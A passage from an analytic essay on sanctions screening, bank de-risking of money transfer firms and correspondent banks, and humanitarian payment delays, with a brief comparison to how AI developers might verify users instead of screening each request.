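- Member states must set the maximum fine for breaking these rules at 10% of a firm's annual turnover or more, and at €5 million or more for individuals.

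The daily check addresses the danger Latvijas Banka described, that a bank will clear a customer once and never check again. The fines exist because banks now rely on each other's checks. The Vienna bank can't see how carefully the Madrid bank checks its customers, so it has to trust that the checks are careful.

The screening rules have applied since 9 January 2025. Euro-area banks had to be able to receive instant payments by the same date and send them by 9 October 2025. Banks in EU countries with other currencies must be able to receive them by 9 January 2027 and send them by 9 July 2027. The ten-second limit is now also law. If the payer's bank has no confirmation within ten seconds that the money has arrived, it must put the payer's account back as it was.

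The exemption is narrow. It doesn't cover regular transfers, which banks have time to review, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). It also doesn't cover other kinds of EU sanctions, such as trade bans, or the sanctions lists of individual member states, the United States or Britain. Anti-money-laundering checks continue too, though the Commission notes that these usually lead to a report after the payment, whereas a sanctions check has to come before it.

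### Objections to the change

The foreign lists are probably the biggest gap. The regulation lets banks go on screening every transfer against the US Treasury's list, and a bank with American business has good reason to do so. The man in Madrid may still lose his payment because he shares a name with someone on that list. In *31 Amendments of Lídia PEREIRA related to 2022/0341(COD)*, Pereira, a member of the European Parliament, proposed that the Commission work on a single list covering EU, national and international sanctions, but the adopted regulation has no such provision. A single list would not have freed banks from American law, but it could have let them run one daily check for everything.

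Some objections were about the work involved. *SEPA and instant payments sanctions compliance*, by the law firm HFW, warns that checking all customers every day may be a heavier burden than screening transactions, depending on how many transactions the customers make. That could be true of a bank with many dormant accounts. But the daily check was not new for most banks. At a workshop in December 2021, experts from 11 of 19 member states told the Commission that all or most firms in their countries already ran regular checks of this kind, and HFW notes that British firms have long done so.

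RedCompass Labs, a payments consultancy, complains that banks must check customers against an up-to-date EU list but get no help in obtaining a reliable one. It cites an answer in the European Commission's *Clarification of requirements of the Instant Payments Regulation*, which came from two workshops where officials took more than 200 questions. If a bank's copy of the list is wrong about a customer, every payment that customer makes that day relies on the error.

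The European Commission predicted that firms would save between €5.5 billion and €7.6 billion a year. This is almost certainly too high. The Commission used a survey of compliance costs to estimate what firms spend on sanctions staff, then reduced that figure in proportion to the transfers that become instant. It treated those staff as if they worked only on euro transfers, but some of them check customers, payments in other currencies and foreign lists, and that work remains.

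A more serious worry is that the new system may miss more sanctioned people. Before the change, a sanctioned person who sent a cross-border instant payment typically faced a customer check at his own bank and a payment check at both banks. Now only the customer check remains. The Commission maintained that this would be just as effective, but it published no catch rates for either method.

The lost checks were partly duplicates, because two banks that check the same misspelled name against the same list will tend to make the same mistake. But they still had some value. At Halifax, a second check, against a different list, flagged Ovsyannikov. If an EU bank missed a listed customer because of a misspelling, the bank at the other end of an instant transfer might have the right spelling, but the regulation no longer allows it to check him against the EU list.

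### No public results so far

The impact assessment set a target of fewer wrongful rejections, but its table of indicators called for no monitoring of that target beyond confirming that firms had adopted the new method. The European Parliament and Council added a requirement that firms report each year what share of their instant payments they rejected because of EU asset freezes and payment bans, with figures going back to October 2022. They also required the Commission to review the rule's effectiveness by 9 October 2028.

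The first reports were due on 9 April 2025. *Regulatory update on payment reporting obligations and on Central Bank accounts*, by the Luxembourg law firm Elvinger Hoss, explains that the European Banking Authority (EBA) considered the deadline unworkable and proposed a twelve-month delay. The Commission issued the reporting forms in October 2025. In April 2026 the EBA was still settling how national authorities should pass on the figures, according to Cyprus Mail's *EBA harmonises reporting for euro payments across the European Union* (2026). No rejection rates for the period since January 2025 appear to be public yet.

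The form in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1979* (2025) collects the number of instant transfers that a firm did not carry out, or froze, because of EU sanctions. It doesn't collect the number that involved a sanctioned person, so nobody will be able to use the figures to calculate what share of alerts were false. It also leaves out payments rejected because of an American or British list, so a bank could report almost no rejections while still rejecting customers' payments.

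Rejections under the EU list should fall to nearly zero, since banks are no longer allowed to run the check that caused them. A low number will show that banks are obeying the rule, but not whether sanctioned people are getting through, because a payment that banks fail to catch isn't recorded as a rejection.

### Checking AI users instead of their requests

An AI gate also has little time to screen a request, because users expect an answer within seconds. The equivalent of the EU's solution would be to check each user in advance and then stop screening their requests for anything that check has already settled. Verified access programmes partly do this.

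Replacing checks on each request with checks on users is harder for AI. Sanctions bans of this kind apply to people, so once both banks have correctly established that their customers are not on the list, a payment between them can't be a payment to a listed person. But a request for help with a toxin is dangerous because of what it asks for and what the user does with the answer. Knowing that the user is a toxicologist makes harm less likely but can't rule it out, and someone else may be using the toxicologist's password.

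A developer would also need to know who its users are. The law requires banks to identify their customers, while an AI developer may have little more than an email address. And there is no official list of people who would misuse an AI model. The developer would have to judge users on weaker evidence, such as an employer or a professional licence, and would turn away some honest people who have neither.

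Banks gave up only one check, for one type of payment, and kept the rest. A developer who followed their example closely would switch off the malware classifier for a network administrator it had verified, leave the toxin classifier on, and review the account's activity afterwards. The daily recheck would be the hardest part to copy. Banks recheck customers daily because a customer can be added to the sanctions list on any day. The developer has no such list, and would probably learn that a trusted user had become dangerous only from the user's requests, so it would have to keep monitoring those requests.

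## Money transfer firms and correspondent banks: accounts closed by category

The man in Madrid can count on his bank to clear his name only while he has an account there. A bank can also reduce its alerts by de-risking, which means closing the accounts of customers who seem likely to cause them. Money transfer firms and small foreign banks are especially vulnerable to these closures because both handle payments for people the bank never meets.

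A money transfer firm might take cash from a Somali nurse in London and pay her mother in Hargeisa. It needs a bank account to move the money in bulk. A bank needs an account at a bank in another country for much the same reason. Suppose a customer of a Fijian bank with no American branch wants to pay an American supplier in dollars. The Fijian bank keeps a dollar account at a bank in New York, known as its correspondent bank, and asks that bank to debit the account and pay the supplier. CPMI, a committee of central banks that works on payment systems, explains that if the banks at either end have no such arrangement with each other, the payment may have to pass through a chain of correspondents.

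Smets (2025), an official of the Bank for International Settlements, said in the speech *Cross-border payments* that every bank in the chain runs its own sanctions and money-laundering checks. The New York bank knows as little about the Fijian customer as the Vienna bank knew about the man in Madrid. If the New York bank decides that serving the Fijian bank isn't worth the trouble and closes its account, all of the Fijian bank's customers lose this payment route to the United States on the same day.

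### Barclays and Dahabshiil

In May 2013 Barclays told Dahabshiil, the largest Somali money transfer firm, that it would close its accounts. It told many similar firms the same. *Somali money matters* (Paice, 2014) reports that Barclays meant to keep only 19 of its 165 remittance clients. *Barclays Settles Dispute With Money Transfer Company Dahabshiil* (Colchester, 2014) puts the number of closures at about 250, which may include related businesses such as bureaux de change.

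Barclays was trying to reduce its exposure to money laundering and terrorist financing across the sector. It had no specific concerns about the firms that took it to court, according to Wolters Kluwer's *United Kingdom*, a legal commentary on the case.

Other banks had already left the business, so Dahabshiil had no obvious replacement. Hammond explains in *Somalia/money transfer* that a money transfer firm needed a bank account to keep its British licence, and that without the licence it could not operate legally in Britain, most of the rest of Europe or Ethiopia. Somalia had no formal banking system to handle the transfers instead. AP cites estimates that Somalis in Britain were sending home about £100 million a year, out of $1.3 billion sent from around the world.

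British banks are largely free to choose their customers, and the government said it could not force one to serve a money transfer firm. Dahabshiil therefore sued under competition law, which forbids a dominant company to abuse its position. It asked the High Court for an interim injunction, an order that would keep the accounts open until a trial. To get one, a claimant has to show that there is a serious issue to be tried and that money paid later would not repair the damage.

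Dahabshiil presented evidence that Barclays had about 70% of the market for banking money remitters in Britain. Barclays offered no figures of its own, and the judge held that against it. He did not accept that Dahabshiil's failure to find another bank proved Barclays was dominant. But he gave that failure heavy weight when comparing what each side stood to lose, because Dahabshiil would have had to shut down before the trial. *International money remitter wins interim injunction against Barclays* (2013), published by Brick Court Chambers, where Dahabshiil's barristers practised, notes that the judge left Barclays' justification for the closures to be examined at trial.

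He granted the injunction on 5 November 2013. According to Bristows' *High Court grants injunctions against Barclays in a non-FRAND competition case* (2013), the court thought Barclays was unlikely to lose money by keeping the accounts open, and the claimants had promised to cover any such losses. Barclays could have agreed that a loss was unlikely and still wanted to close the accounts. It was worried about a small chance of a very large fine, and a money transfer firm's promise to pay would be worth little against a fine of that size.

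Barclays obtained permission to appeal, and the court scheduled the trial for October 2014, but the two sides settled in April. Dahabshiil got a transition period to move its business elsewhere. Colchester cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that neither side paid the other. The injunction therefore only delayed the closure, and no court decided whether a dominant bank may drop an entire line of business without suspecting the customers.

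The British government did little to help. It suggested that Somalis use small remittance companies that needed no bank account. Paice objects that this meant sending people from regulated firms to unregulated ones because of a worry about money laundering. The government also refused to indemnify banks against fines, citing the risk to taxpayers. That was a reasonable concern for a finance ministry, but campaigners wanted Barclays to carry the same risk without compensation.

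### The expected cost of an innocent customer

Barclays explained its decision in a public statement quoted by AP. The bank said that if criminals used its accounts, it "could be punished by our regulators and potentially fined", as other global banks had been.

American sanctions law goes further because liability is strict, so OFAC can impose a civil penalty even on a bank that had no reason to know a payment was illegal. Good controls and promptly reporting a violation reduce the penalty but don't remove the liability. Money-laundering fines, Barclays' main worry, are mostly for weak controls, so a careful bank has a better defence against them.

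As a hypothetical example, suppose a bank earns $500 a year from a customer after compliance costs, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that serving the customer will lead to a $50 million penalty that year. The expected loss is $5,000, ten times what the bank earns from the customer, so the bank closes the account.

The bank then does the same to everyone in that category. With 10,000 such customers, it would earn $5 million a year and expect to pay $50 million because of one of them. Closing all the accounts saves the bank $45 million, but 9,999 innocent customers lose theirs. In screening terms, the false positive rate within the category is 100%, and the false share is 99.99%, slightly worse than in the worked example of a million payments.

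A bank could instead investigate each customer and drop only the bad ones. For these customers to be worth keeping, the investigations would have to remove more than 90% of the risk if they were free, and more than 96% if they cost $300 a year per customer. The bank would struggle to know whether its investigations were that good, because 10,000 customers would produce only about one true case a year, and the bank would see it only if somebody caught it.

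The result depends heavily on the size of the penalty. At a 1 in 10,000 chance, the bank breaks even if the penalty is $5 million. If its managers expected something like the $466,912 that Apple paid over its dealings with SIS, the expected loss would be about $47 and they would keep every customer. If they expected something like the $8.9 billion that BNP Paribas paid in 2014 for breaching American sanctions on Sudan, Cuba and Iran, a fine listed in ICC UAE's *Challenges in correspondent banking maintaining and managing relationships* (2024), they would keep customers only if the chance were below about 1 in 18 million. BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to breaking the law deliberately, so its fine is a poor guide to what an honest mistake costs, though managers tend to remember fines like that.

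The calculation leaves out the innocent customer's losses. Barclays would have lost only the income from one client, even though Dahabshiil could have lost its whole business. To make the bank in the example keep its customers, a reform would have to cut the expected penalty by $4,500 per customer per year, or make each wrongful closure cost the bank that much. Any company that bears the losses from rare disasters but not from wrongful refusals faces a version of this problem, including an AI developer deciding whom to refuse.

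### Fewer correspondents and more payments

The best international figures on correspondent banking come from SWIFT, the network that carries banks' payment messages. CPMI (2023) used them to count active correspondents, meaning banks that sent or received payment messages between a given pair of countries. The count includes a bank once for each pair of countries it is active between, so it measures links rather than banks.

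| Region | Change in active correspondents, 2011–22 | Change for US dollar payments |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | −34.2% | −40.9% |
| Americas, except Northern America | −47.1% | −49.9% |
| Asia | −29.9% | −39.1% |
| Eastern Europe | −34.0% | −45.6% |
| Rest of Europe | −34.2% | −41.4% |
| Northern America | −19.4% | −19.1% |
| Oceania | −37.8% | −55.1% |

CPMI's annual series ended with the 2022 data, and Smets was still using the same period in October 2025. These figures don't show whether the decline continued after 2022.

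The number of payments rose even as banks lost correspondents. CPMI's figures for Jamaica show 47% fewer foreign counterparties and a 170% rise in the number of payment messages. Banks that lose one correspondent can often send payments through another, so counting lost links overstates the loss of access. It also doesn't show how little access some places have left. The average country in Micronesia had direct links with 5.8 other countries in 2011 and 3.5 in 2022, compared with 98.5 for the average country in northern Europe. Smets adds that payments cost more in countries with less access to correspondents.

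The IMF's *Recent Trends in Correspondent Banking Relationships* (2017) found that cross-border payments had remained stable and economic activity was largely unaffected, although a limited number of countries had become more fragile. But much of the decline in correspondent banking was still to come. CPMI's annual figures imply that Africa had lost about 14% of its active correspondents by the end of 2016, less than half of the eventual fall.

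National totals can also hide losses at particular companies. Economists at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development and German research institutes looked for such losses in emerging Europe (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023, *Broken Relationships*). They combined individual firms' export records with confidential data on which local banks had lost correspondents because of stricter enforcement of financial crime rules. When a local bank lost correspondents, some of the companies that borrowed from it exported less and others stopped exporting altogether. The companies made up only part of the loss by selling more at home, so their total revenue and employment fell.

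The rise in domestic sales suggests that these companies still had goods to sell but had trouble getting paid from abroad. If the banks that lost correspondents had simply had weaker customers, those customers would probably not have sold more at home just as their exports fell. A 2024 version of *Broken Relationships* adds that some companies closed down entirely, and that the countries most exposed to the withdrawal exported less of the affected products. The losses were therefore large enough to show up in national exports of those products.

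### Low profits, real risks and pressure from supervisors

The expected-penalty calculation can explain Barclays' behaviour, but banks may also drop customers simply because they earn too little from them. The US Treasury's *De-Risking Strategy* (2023), which Congress requested, concluded that profitability was the primary factor in banks' decisions. It listed small money transfer firms, charities working in dangerous places, and foreign banks that send few payments as the customers most affected. For correspondent banks, TXF's *Why are banks withdrawing from correspondent banking* cites an industry estimate that the average cost of maintaining a relationship had risen from $40,000 to $75,000.

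This explanation is less separate than it seems, because much of the extra cost comes from compliance. In the worked example, another $600 a year in checks would turn a $500 profit into a $100 loss, and the bank would close the account without considering a penalty. The Treasury listed compliance costs, sanctions and unclear regulatory expectations among the factors that affect profitability. But the two explanations have different remedies. A bank that only wanted more profit could raise its fees by a few hundred dollars, while the bank in the example would need another $4,500 a year from a customer who brings in a $500 profit.

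Low profit is also an unlikely reason for some closures. Barclays ended its relationship with Wafic Saïd, a wealthy businessman, after more than 40 years. He sued, and in 2016 Barclays apologised for how it had ended the relationship and confirmed that its decision was not based on any wrongdoing in the accounts, according to 5RB's *Bank apologises in joint public statement* (2016). Saïd was one customer rather than a category, but his accounts were probably not too small to be worth keeping.

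CPMI's figures only partly support a more flattering explanation, that banks are leaving places and businesses that really are riskier. The explanation fits the extremes, since Iran and Syria each lost more than 80% of their foreign counterparties. But northern Europe lost 35.8% of its active correspondents while western Africa lost only 22.5%, and few compliance officers would consider northern Europe riskier. Banks in northern Europe probably had more spare links to give up, and some of the decline everywhere must be due to ordinary pruning and mergers.

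The currency figures are also inconclusive. Dollar links fell faster than links in general almost everywhere, which is consistent with banks fearing American penalties. But euro links fell even faster than dollar links in the Caribbean and in four of Africa's five sub-regions. American law can't be the only reason, unless banks that stopped handling a customer's dollar business often stopped handling its business in other currencies too.

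Money transfer firms carry real risks. In a case about a firm known only as N, the High Court found that a service that moves money for honest businesses is also useful to fraudsters, including those who sell fake investments by telephone. Royal Bank of Scotland had frozen N's accounts and ended the relationship without notice. N sued, and lost in 2019. Addleshaw Goddard's *N v The Royal Bank of Scotland Plc [2019] EWHC 1770 (Comm)* treats the ruling as reassurance for banks that act in exceptional cases on genuine suspicions of financial crime.

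Barclays could fairly have said that it shouldn't have to wait for such a suspicion. It couldn't see Dahabshiil's customers, so it would have had to trust Dahabshiil's checks on people sending cash to a country with no formal banking system, and it would have paid the fine if those checks had failed. No one had made it responsible for keeping Somalia supplied with money. Its market share had become so large partly because its competitors had left, and as the last bank to leave, it was the one that got sued. These are good arguments for sharing the risk with the government, but weaker arguments that Dahabshiil in particular was too risky, which Barclays never tried to show.

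Supervisors may also have encouraged closures. American bank examiners used to consider "reputation risk", the danger that a bank's customers would give it a bad name. Jonathan Gould heads the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In Consumer Finance Monitor's *FDIC, OCC adopt debanking final rule* (2026), he says that regulators and banks too often used reputation risk as a pretext. This is a notable admission from a regulator, although he was criticising earlier policy while abolishing it. American policy also wouldn't explain the closure of accounts in Britain or of euro links in Africa.

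Profit and fear of penalties together probably explain most closures of small customers' accounts. Banks spend money on compliance to avoid penalties, and that spending makes small accounts less profitable. The expected-penalty model is most useful for explaining why a bank closes an account when it has no complaint against the customer, but not all of the fall in correspondent links is evidence for the model.

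### Who loses an account

A bank can exclude people of one nationality without mentioning nationality. Barclays chose which accounts to close by line of business, and many of the people who stood to suffer were Somalis. This makes unequal treatment hard to find in banks' records. In 2023 the FCA asked banks and payment firms why they had closed accounts over the previous year, and none reported doing so mainly because of a customer's political views. Barclays could have said just as truthfully in 2013 that it was not closing accounts mainly because customers were Somali. A supervisor would have to compare closure rates between groups, and then ask whether differences in risk were large enough to justify the gaps.

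*As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* (Berry, 2026) reports that banks in the United States had recently closed the accounts of more than 20,000 consumers abruptly. Experts believed the banks were responding to the Trump administration's restrictive immigration policies. The number alone can't establish this, because banks close accounts for many reasons. If the experts are right, the banks were reacting to a change in the political climate, without new evidence about the customers.

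### New rules on closing accounts

The same administration had issued an executive order on "fair banking", which President Trump signed in August 2025. According to *Executive Order Briefing* (Nelson and Moran, 2025), the order directed regulators to remove reputation risk from their supervision, prohibited account closures based on politics or religion, and called for affected customers to be reinstated. The briefing also points to tensions with anti-money-laundering and sanctions law, which the order left in place.

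The OCC and another bank supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, issued a joint rule in April 2026 to carry out part of the order, and it took effect on 9 June. The Federal Reserve had proposed a similar rule in February, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026). The joint rule mainly restrains the regulators, who may not push a bank to drop a customer over political or religious views, or solely over a lawful but politically disfavoured business that seems bad for the bank's reputation, according to WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments*.

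This rule would have done little for a firm in Dahabshiil's position, because Barclays cited money laundering and terrorist financing, and banks could still act on both. It also wouldn't change the worked example, because the $5,000 expected loss comes from a legal penalty, not damage to reputation.

The OCC's September 2025 guidance could have more effect. "Politicized or unlawful debanking" may now count against a national bank when it applies to open a branch or merge with another bank, according to Woods Rogers' *"Fair Banking" Executive Order Directs Federal Regulators to Address Debanking* (2025). A bank that wants a merger approved might well value the approval at more than $4,500 a customer. But a bank that drops a whole sector because of the sector's crime risk can argue that its decision was neither political nor unlawful.

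There is little sign so far that banks have stopped de-risking. In a survey published in August, financial institutions were still looking to reduce their exposure, and digital assets were their largest concern (Ryan, 2026, *Banks are derisking balance sheets, cutting crypto, exclusive survey finds*). The joint rule was less than three months old by then, so the survey is weak evidence about the rule's effects.

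Other reforms deal with what the bank tells the customer. American banks must not reveal that they have filed a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the government, which can make them reluctant to explain a closure at all. The *Joint Statement on SAR Confidentiality* (2026), from the bank regulators and FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, responds to banks that had asked what they could safely say. FinCEN said in September that the confidentiality rules don't stop banks from discussing suspicious transactions or account closures with customers, but the statement doesn't require them to. Pratt (2026), in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, argues that the statement should have included that requirement.

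Regulations made in 2025 require British banks and payment firms to give a specific reason when they end an open-ended payment contract, with exceptions for matters such as suspected serious crime. They must also give at least 90 days' notice, up from two months. The rules cover only contracts signed on or after 28 April 2026, so most existing customers don't benefit, and it is too early to judge the results.

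Explaining why an account is being closed helps a customer if the bank has made a factual mistake, such as confusing two people with the same name, but it gives the customer little to dispute if the bank has correctly identified the business and doesn't want to serve it. More notice helps only if another bank will take the customer. Dahabshiil had eleven months between Barclays' notice and the settlement, and was still looking for an alternative on the day it settled.

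## Aid organisations: delayed payments and legal exemptions

Dahabshiil faced losing its bank account, but aid organisations more often have their transfers delayed. In a 2017 survey of American charities working abroad, 37% said banks had delayed their transfers and 6% said banks had closed their accounts, according to Devex's *De-risking is causing significant banking problems for two-thirds of US nonprofits*.

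Governments have tried to solve this by changing the law. In December 2022 the UN Security Council exempted humanitarian payments from its asset freezes. The exemption is a test of whether legal permission is enough to get an innocent payment through a bank's sanctions screening.

### A transfer from Kuwait to a Syrian charity

The most detailed account of these delays comes from Syria's civil war. Gordon, Robinson and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of bank de-risking on the humanitarian response to the Syrian crisis*, interviewed staff from 73 aid organisations, most of which worked from Turkey. One was a small charity for Syrian women with a budget of just under $2 million. It was expecting $120,000 from Kuwait, meant as cash support for women and girls detained in Syria, and another $40,000 from Malaysia. Both sums had to pass through several hands:

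1. **The sending bank, in Kuwait.** It sent both transfers. If it had stopped the Kuwaiti donation, the donor could have asked why.
2. **The correspondent bank.** It rejected both transfers and returned the money. Neither the donors nor the charity had an account there, so it had no customer among them to answer to.
3. **The receiving bank, in Turkey.** It told the charity that it would accept only money from UN sources. The charity at least knew where it stood, and opened an account at another bank. The money arrived after a further four months.
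4. **The last stretch, into Syria.** The war had destroyed most of the banking system outside government territory. Charities had to carry cash across the border or use hawala, an informal network of money dealers.

The charity said that by then several of the intended recipients had given up on the money and decided to take a boat from Turkey to Europe.

Most of the organisations could not find out which correspondent bank had held up a payment, or why. The bank often returned the money without asking for documents, so the charity could not correct a mistake or learn how to avoid another. One finance director, whose charity had its own compliance department, told the researchers that a payment would go through one week and an identical one would be stopped the next month. Eight established Islamic charities gave similar examples of transfers of about $150,000 from the same donor, through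 the same receiving bank and for the same programme, of which some went through immediately, some were delayed and some were returned.

In four cases, a bank blocked every payment to an Islamic charity when acting as the correspondent, but handled payments for the charity's other offices when they were its own customers. Like the bank in Madrid, it could clear an organisation more easily when it held the documents.

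### How much money was stuck

Gordon and colleagues estimated that 60 of the organisations had 35% of their donors' money stuck between banks at any one time, for four to six months. They concluded that the cash available to aid groups had fallen by at least 35%, and that it arrived three to five months later than before.

These figures are rough. The paper says "as much as 35%" of the money was stuck but later puts the loss at "at least 35%", and 35% is unlikely to be both the maximum and the minimum. The researchers also found people by snowball sampling, in which each contact suggests others, so charities with banking trouble may well have led them to others with the same trouble. Still, they estimated that the 60 organisations handled about half the aid passing through Turkey. If that is right, about a sixth of the total was stuck even if every other payment arrived on time.

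Payment delays harmed charities when the timing mattered or the money never arrived. By contrast, if every payment came exactly five months late, a charity would go short for five months and then receive its normal income. One charity planned to give coats, hats and gloves to about 3,000 displaced people in Idlib, but a correspondent bank held the money for five months, by which time the people had moved on and winter was over. Another had already spent a $175,000 donation when the correspondent bank sent it back to the donor, and the charity went into liquidation.

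### A random sample and a sample of 19

The American survey used a much stronger method. Researchers drew a random sample from 8,665 charities and interviewed finance staff at 305 of them by telephone, with a response rate of 38% (Hall, 2017, *Together Project Roundtable on Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits*). The main finding was that two-thirds of US charities working abroad had trouble with financial services (Charity & Security Network, 2017). The network, which published the survey, campaigns for charities' access to banking.

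The survey's margin of error of 5.4 percentage points accounts for random sampling error, but not for the possibility that charities with banking trouble were more likely to respond. Even if none of the charities that failed to respond had any trouble, the true share with trouble would still be about a quarter.

Hall also breaks the results down by type of charity:

| Charities | Transfers delayed | Account refused | Account closed |
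|---|---|---|---|
| With US government support | 33.8% | 12.7% | 11.3% |
| Without it | 37.8% | 8.7% | 4.8% |
| Faith-based | 37.9% | 8.4% | 6.3% |
| Secular | 36.4% | 10.2% | 6.3% |

The table shows no sign that government support reassured banks, even though the government had presumably looked at the charities before paying them. The higher closure rate among supported charities is probably based on about eight organisations, too few to conclude that government money makes things worse. Faith-based and secular charities did about equally well, but the faith-based group combines all religions, so we can't tell from this comparison whether banks treat Muslim charities differently.

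*The Landscape of Debanking Within Muslim Charities*, a British study published by the Muslim Charities Forum in January 2025, found that 68% of responding Muslim-led charities had difficulty opening accounts and 42% had lost banking services completely. Only 19 charities responded, according to Newsio's *Muslim charities still being debanked despite Farage furore* (2025), so the percentages represent 13 and eight charities, respectively.

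Even if the 19 had been a random sample, the true share that had lost service could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 67%. But the sample was not random, because the charities chose whether to respond. Those with a grievance had more reason to take part, but the researchers said that many charities feared the stigma of being known to have lost an account, which would have made them less likely to respond. Nobody can tell which effect was larger.

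The study also had no comparison group of other charities, so its 68% figure can't show that Muslim charities fare worse. Civil Society's *Banks told to improve Islamophobia training as Muslim charities report access issues* (2025) mentions a separate estimate that nine in ten charities of all kinds had banking difficulties in the previous two years, but the questions were different, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

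Nineteen charities are enough to establish that payment delays happen, but not how often. One that ran a hospital in a conflict zone could not pay its doctors and nurses for two months. Another waited a year for a payment meant for Syrian refugee children with cancer. A third, working in the Middle East, said unpaid local suppliers had come to its offices and demanded their money at gunpoint.

### What Resolution 2664 permits

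An asset freeze forbids making money or goods available to anyone on the list. Aid organisations can easily do this by accident, for example if a listed armed group charges their lorries to use a road it controls. Before 2022, exemptions for aid varied from one UN sanctions programme to another.

Resolution 2664 created a standing exemption from UN asset freezes for the payments, goods and services needed to deliver humanitarian aid or support basic human needs. Fourteen of the Security Council's fifteen members voted for it and India abstained, according to the United Nations' *Adopting Resolution 2664 (2022), Security Council Approves Humanitarian Exemption to Asset Freeze* (2022). The exemption covers "processing" a payment, which is what banks do. Aid providers must make reasonable efforts to keep benefits from reaching listed people, but the exemption still applies if those efforts don't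 fully succeed. *Interpretive Note on Resolution 2664* (2023), from HLS PILAC, a Harvard programme on the law of armed conflict, interprets this as a deliberate rejection of a "zero-tolerance" approach.

At first the exemption covered the sanctions on Islamic State and al-Qaeda for only two years. In Syria, where a former al-Qaeda affiliate held territory, this was the most important part of the exemption. The Council voted unanimously to keep it in December 2024, in Resolution 2761, and the extension has no end date (Security Council Report, 2024).

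The exemption has limits that a cautious bank would notice:

- It applies only to the UN's own asset freezes. The United States, the European Union and Britain also have sanctions of their own, including the American and European ones on Syria's largest banks during the war, and each has to write its own exemptions.
- It covers only certain organisations. The text, reprinted by Officiële Bekendmakingen (2023), the Dutch government's official gazette service, includes charities in UN response plans and appeals, along with their grantees and partners "while and to the extent that they are acting in those capacities". The United Arab Emirates, which voted in favour, warned that this might leave out some genuine aid groups.
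- It leaves the laws on money laundering and terrorist financing as they were.
- It permits banks to process aid payments but doesn't require them to.

### Have payments recovered?

The exemption has probably not reduced payment delays by much, although nobody appears to have repeated the Syrian estimate or the American random-sample survey since it took effect. Later surveys are small and use different questions.

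*Financial access challenges specific to non-profit organisations, notably local and faith-based organisations* (Spencer and Alderson, 2025) reports on an October 2024 survey of aid organisations with 23 respondents. About 80% had heard of Resolution 2664, but only 10%, or about two organisations, had noticed any change in the difficulty of transferring funds. More than half were unsure whether the resolution had had any practical effect on their work. This would be hard for a charity to judge if it couldn't see why its payments were stopped, because it would also struggle to tell why they had started to go through.

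Charity & Security Network's *Shadow Report Submission to Financial Action Task Force* includes a more recent survey, from November and December 2025. The Task Force sets international standards against money laundering, and the network was urging it to give the United States lower marks. Of the 20 non-profits surveyed, 15 reported delayed or rejected wire transfers since 2016, and nine said they had received no explanation for restrictions. Three said their access had improved because of broad licences for aid that the US Treasury issued in December 2022 and the guidance that followed. Seven had noticed no change, and ten were unsure.

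Because the questions covered the period since 2016, many of the delays could date from before the exemption. One respondent said that access had improved slightly in Syria but had stayed the same or worsened in Lebanon and Yemen. The improvement in Syria may be due more to the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024 than to the Security Council's actions.

The network also questioned 11 banks and funders. Over the previous three years, four had closed or restricted non-profits' accounts or ended their funding, while two had restored or expanded services. Six described the environment as increasingly restrictive. This group was also self-selected, but some of the institutions restricting services themselves complained about excessive caution.

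Other accounts suggest the delays have continued. Jaeger writes in *Overcoming derisking of humanitarian payment channels to regions impacted by sanctions* that transfers still often take several extra months or fail entirely, despite both resolutions. An aid organisation in Afghanistan told Spencer and Alderson's meeting that its international transfers were still arriving very late. In Britain, Muslim Charities Forum's *Strengthening Financial Inclusion Through Responsible Philanthropy* (2026) says that banks mostly give charities little or no reason for restricting them, and that banks that do give a reason usually say the charity is outside their "risk appetite".

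The exemption may still have helped. The International Peace Institute's *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action* (2024) reports that it has had a positive effect on humanitarian operations, including those under the Islamic State and al-Qaeda sanctions. A charity that no longer fears breaking UN sanctions may start a project it would otherwise have avoided, even if its bank processes payments no faster than before.

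### Why permission did not move the money

The exemption depends on who is providing the aid, in what capacity and for what purpose, but the payment message that screening software checks contains little of this information. A charity could write "humanitarian aid for Syria" in the free-text field, but the word "Syria" might itself stop the payment. Anyone else could also write it, just as anyone can tell an AI model that they are authorised to ask a question.

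Staff at several major British banks told Gordon and colleagues that their banks automatically froze any payment bound for Syria, or involving an organisation with "Syria" in its name, until someone had examined it closely. Spencer and Alderson describe a similar rule, under which "Islamic" or "Muslim" next to the name of a high-risk place often triggers a hold. Five new Syrian charities changed their names and found that their payments became more predictable, although their activities and compliance procedures had stayed the same. An exemption from the asset freeze doesn't prevent a hold of this kind, because the bank is reacting to a word in the payment and not to a match with a listed person.

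Banks also use commercial databases that go well beyond the official lists. Three Islamic charities told the researchers that they considered their entries in one such database inaccurate and damaging. They decided, on legal advice, not to challenge the entries because a public dispute could have hurt their reputations further. A UN exemption would not have corrected the entries.

Even if one bank recognises the exemption, the others on the route decide for themselves. Suppose each aid payment must go through three banks, and each bank independently approves 90% of legitimate payments. About 73% of legitimate payments would get through all three. If one bank started approving every legitimate payment, the figure would rise only to 81%.

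The banks' decisions are not always independent, and that can be worse for a charity. One major European charity used to send euros from its British bank to its account at Cham Bank in Damascus, until a German correspondent bank changed its internal policy in 2016 and blocked every transfer. Cham Bank suggested correspondents in Kuwait, but those payments also passed through German banks, which rejected them. The British and Syrian banks could not have solved this by changing their own decisions.

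A bank that wants to use the exemption must decide whether a payment qualifies. It may face a penalty if the money reaches a listed group through an organisation the exemption doesn't cover, so it has the same incentive to refuse a payment as to close a risky account. Scott Paul of the charity Oxfam America complained in 2017 that regulators "impose steep penalties for undercompliance but none for overcompliance". Resolution 2664 made it lawful to release some payments but added no penalty for holding them.

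Supervisors can also discourage banks from releasing payments that the law allows. One respondent in the network's 2025 survey said official statements had become friendlier to non-profits but bank examiners had not. Examiners still questioned where a charity's money came from, even when most of it came from the US government. Eight of the 11 banks and funders said American agencies rarely gave them clear guidance on dealing with non-profits.

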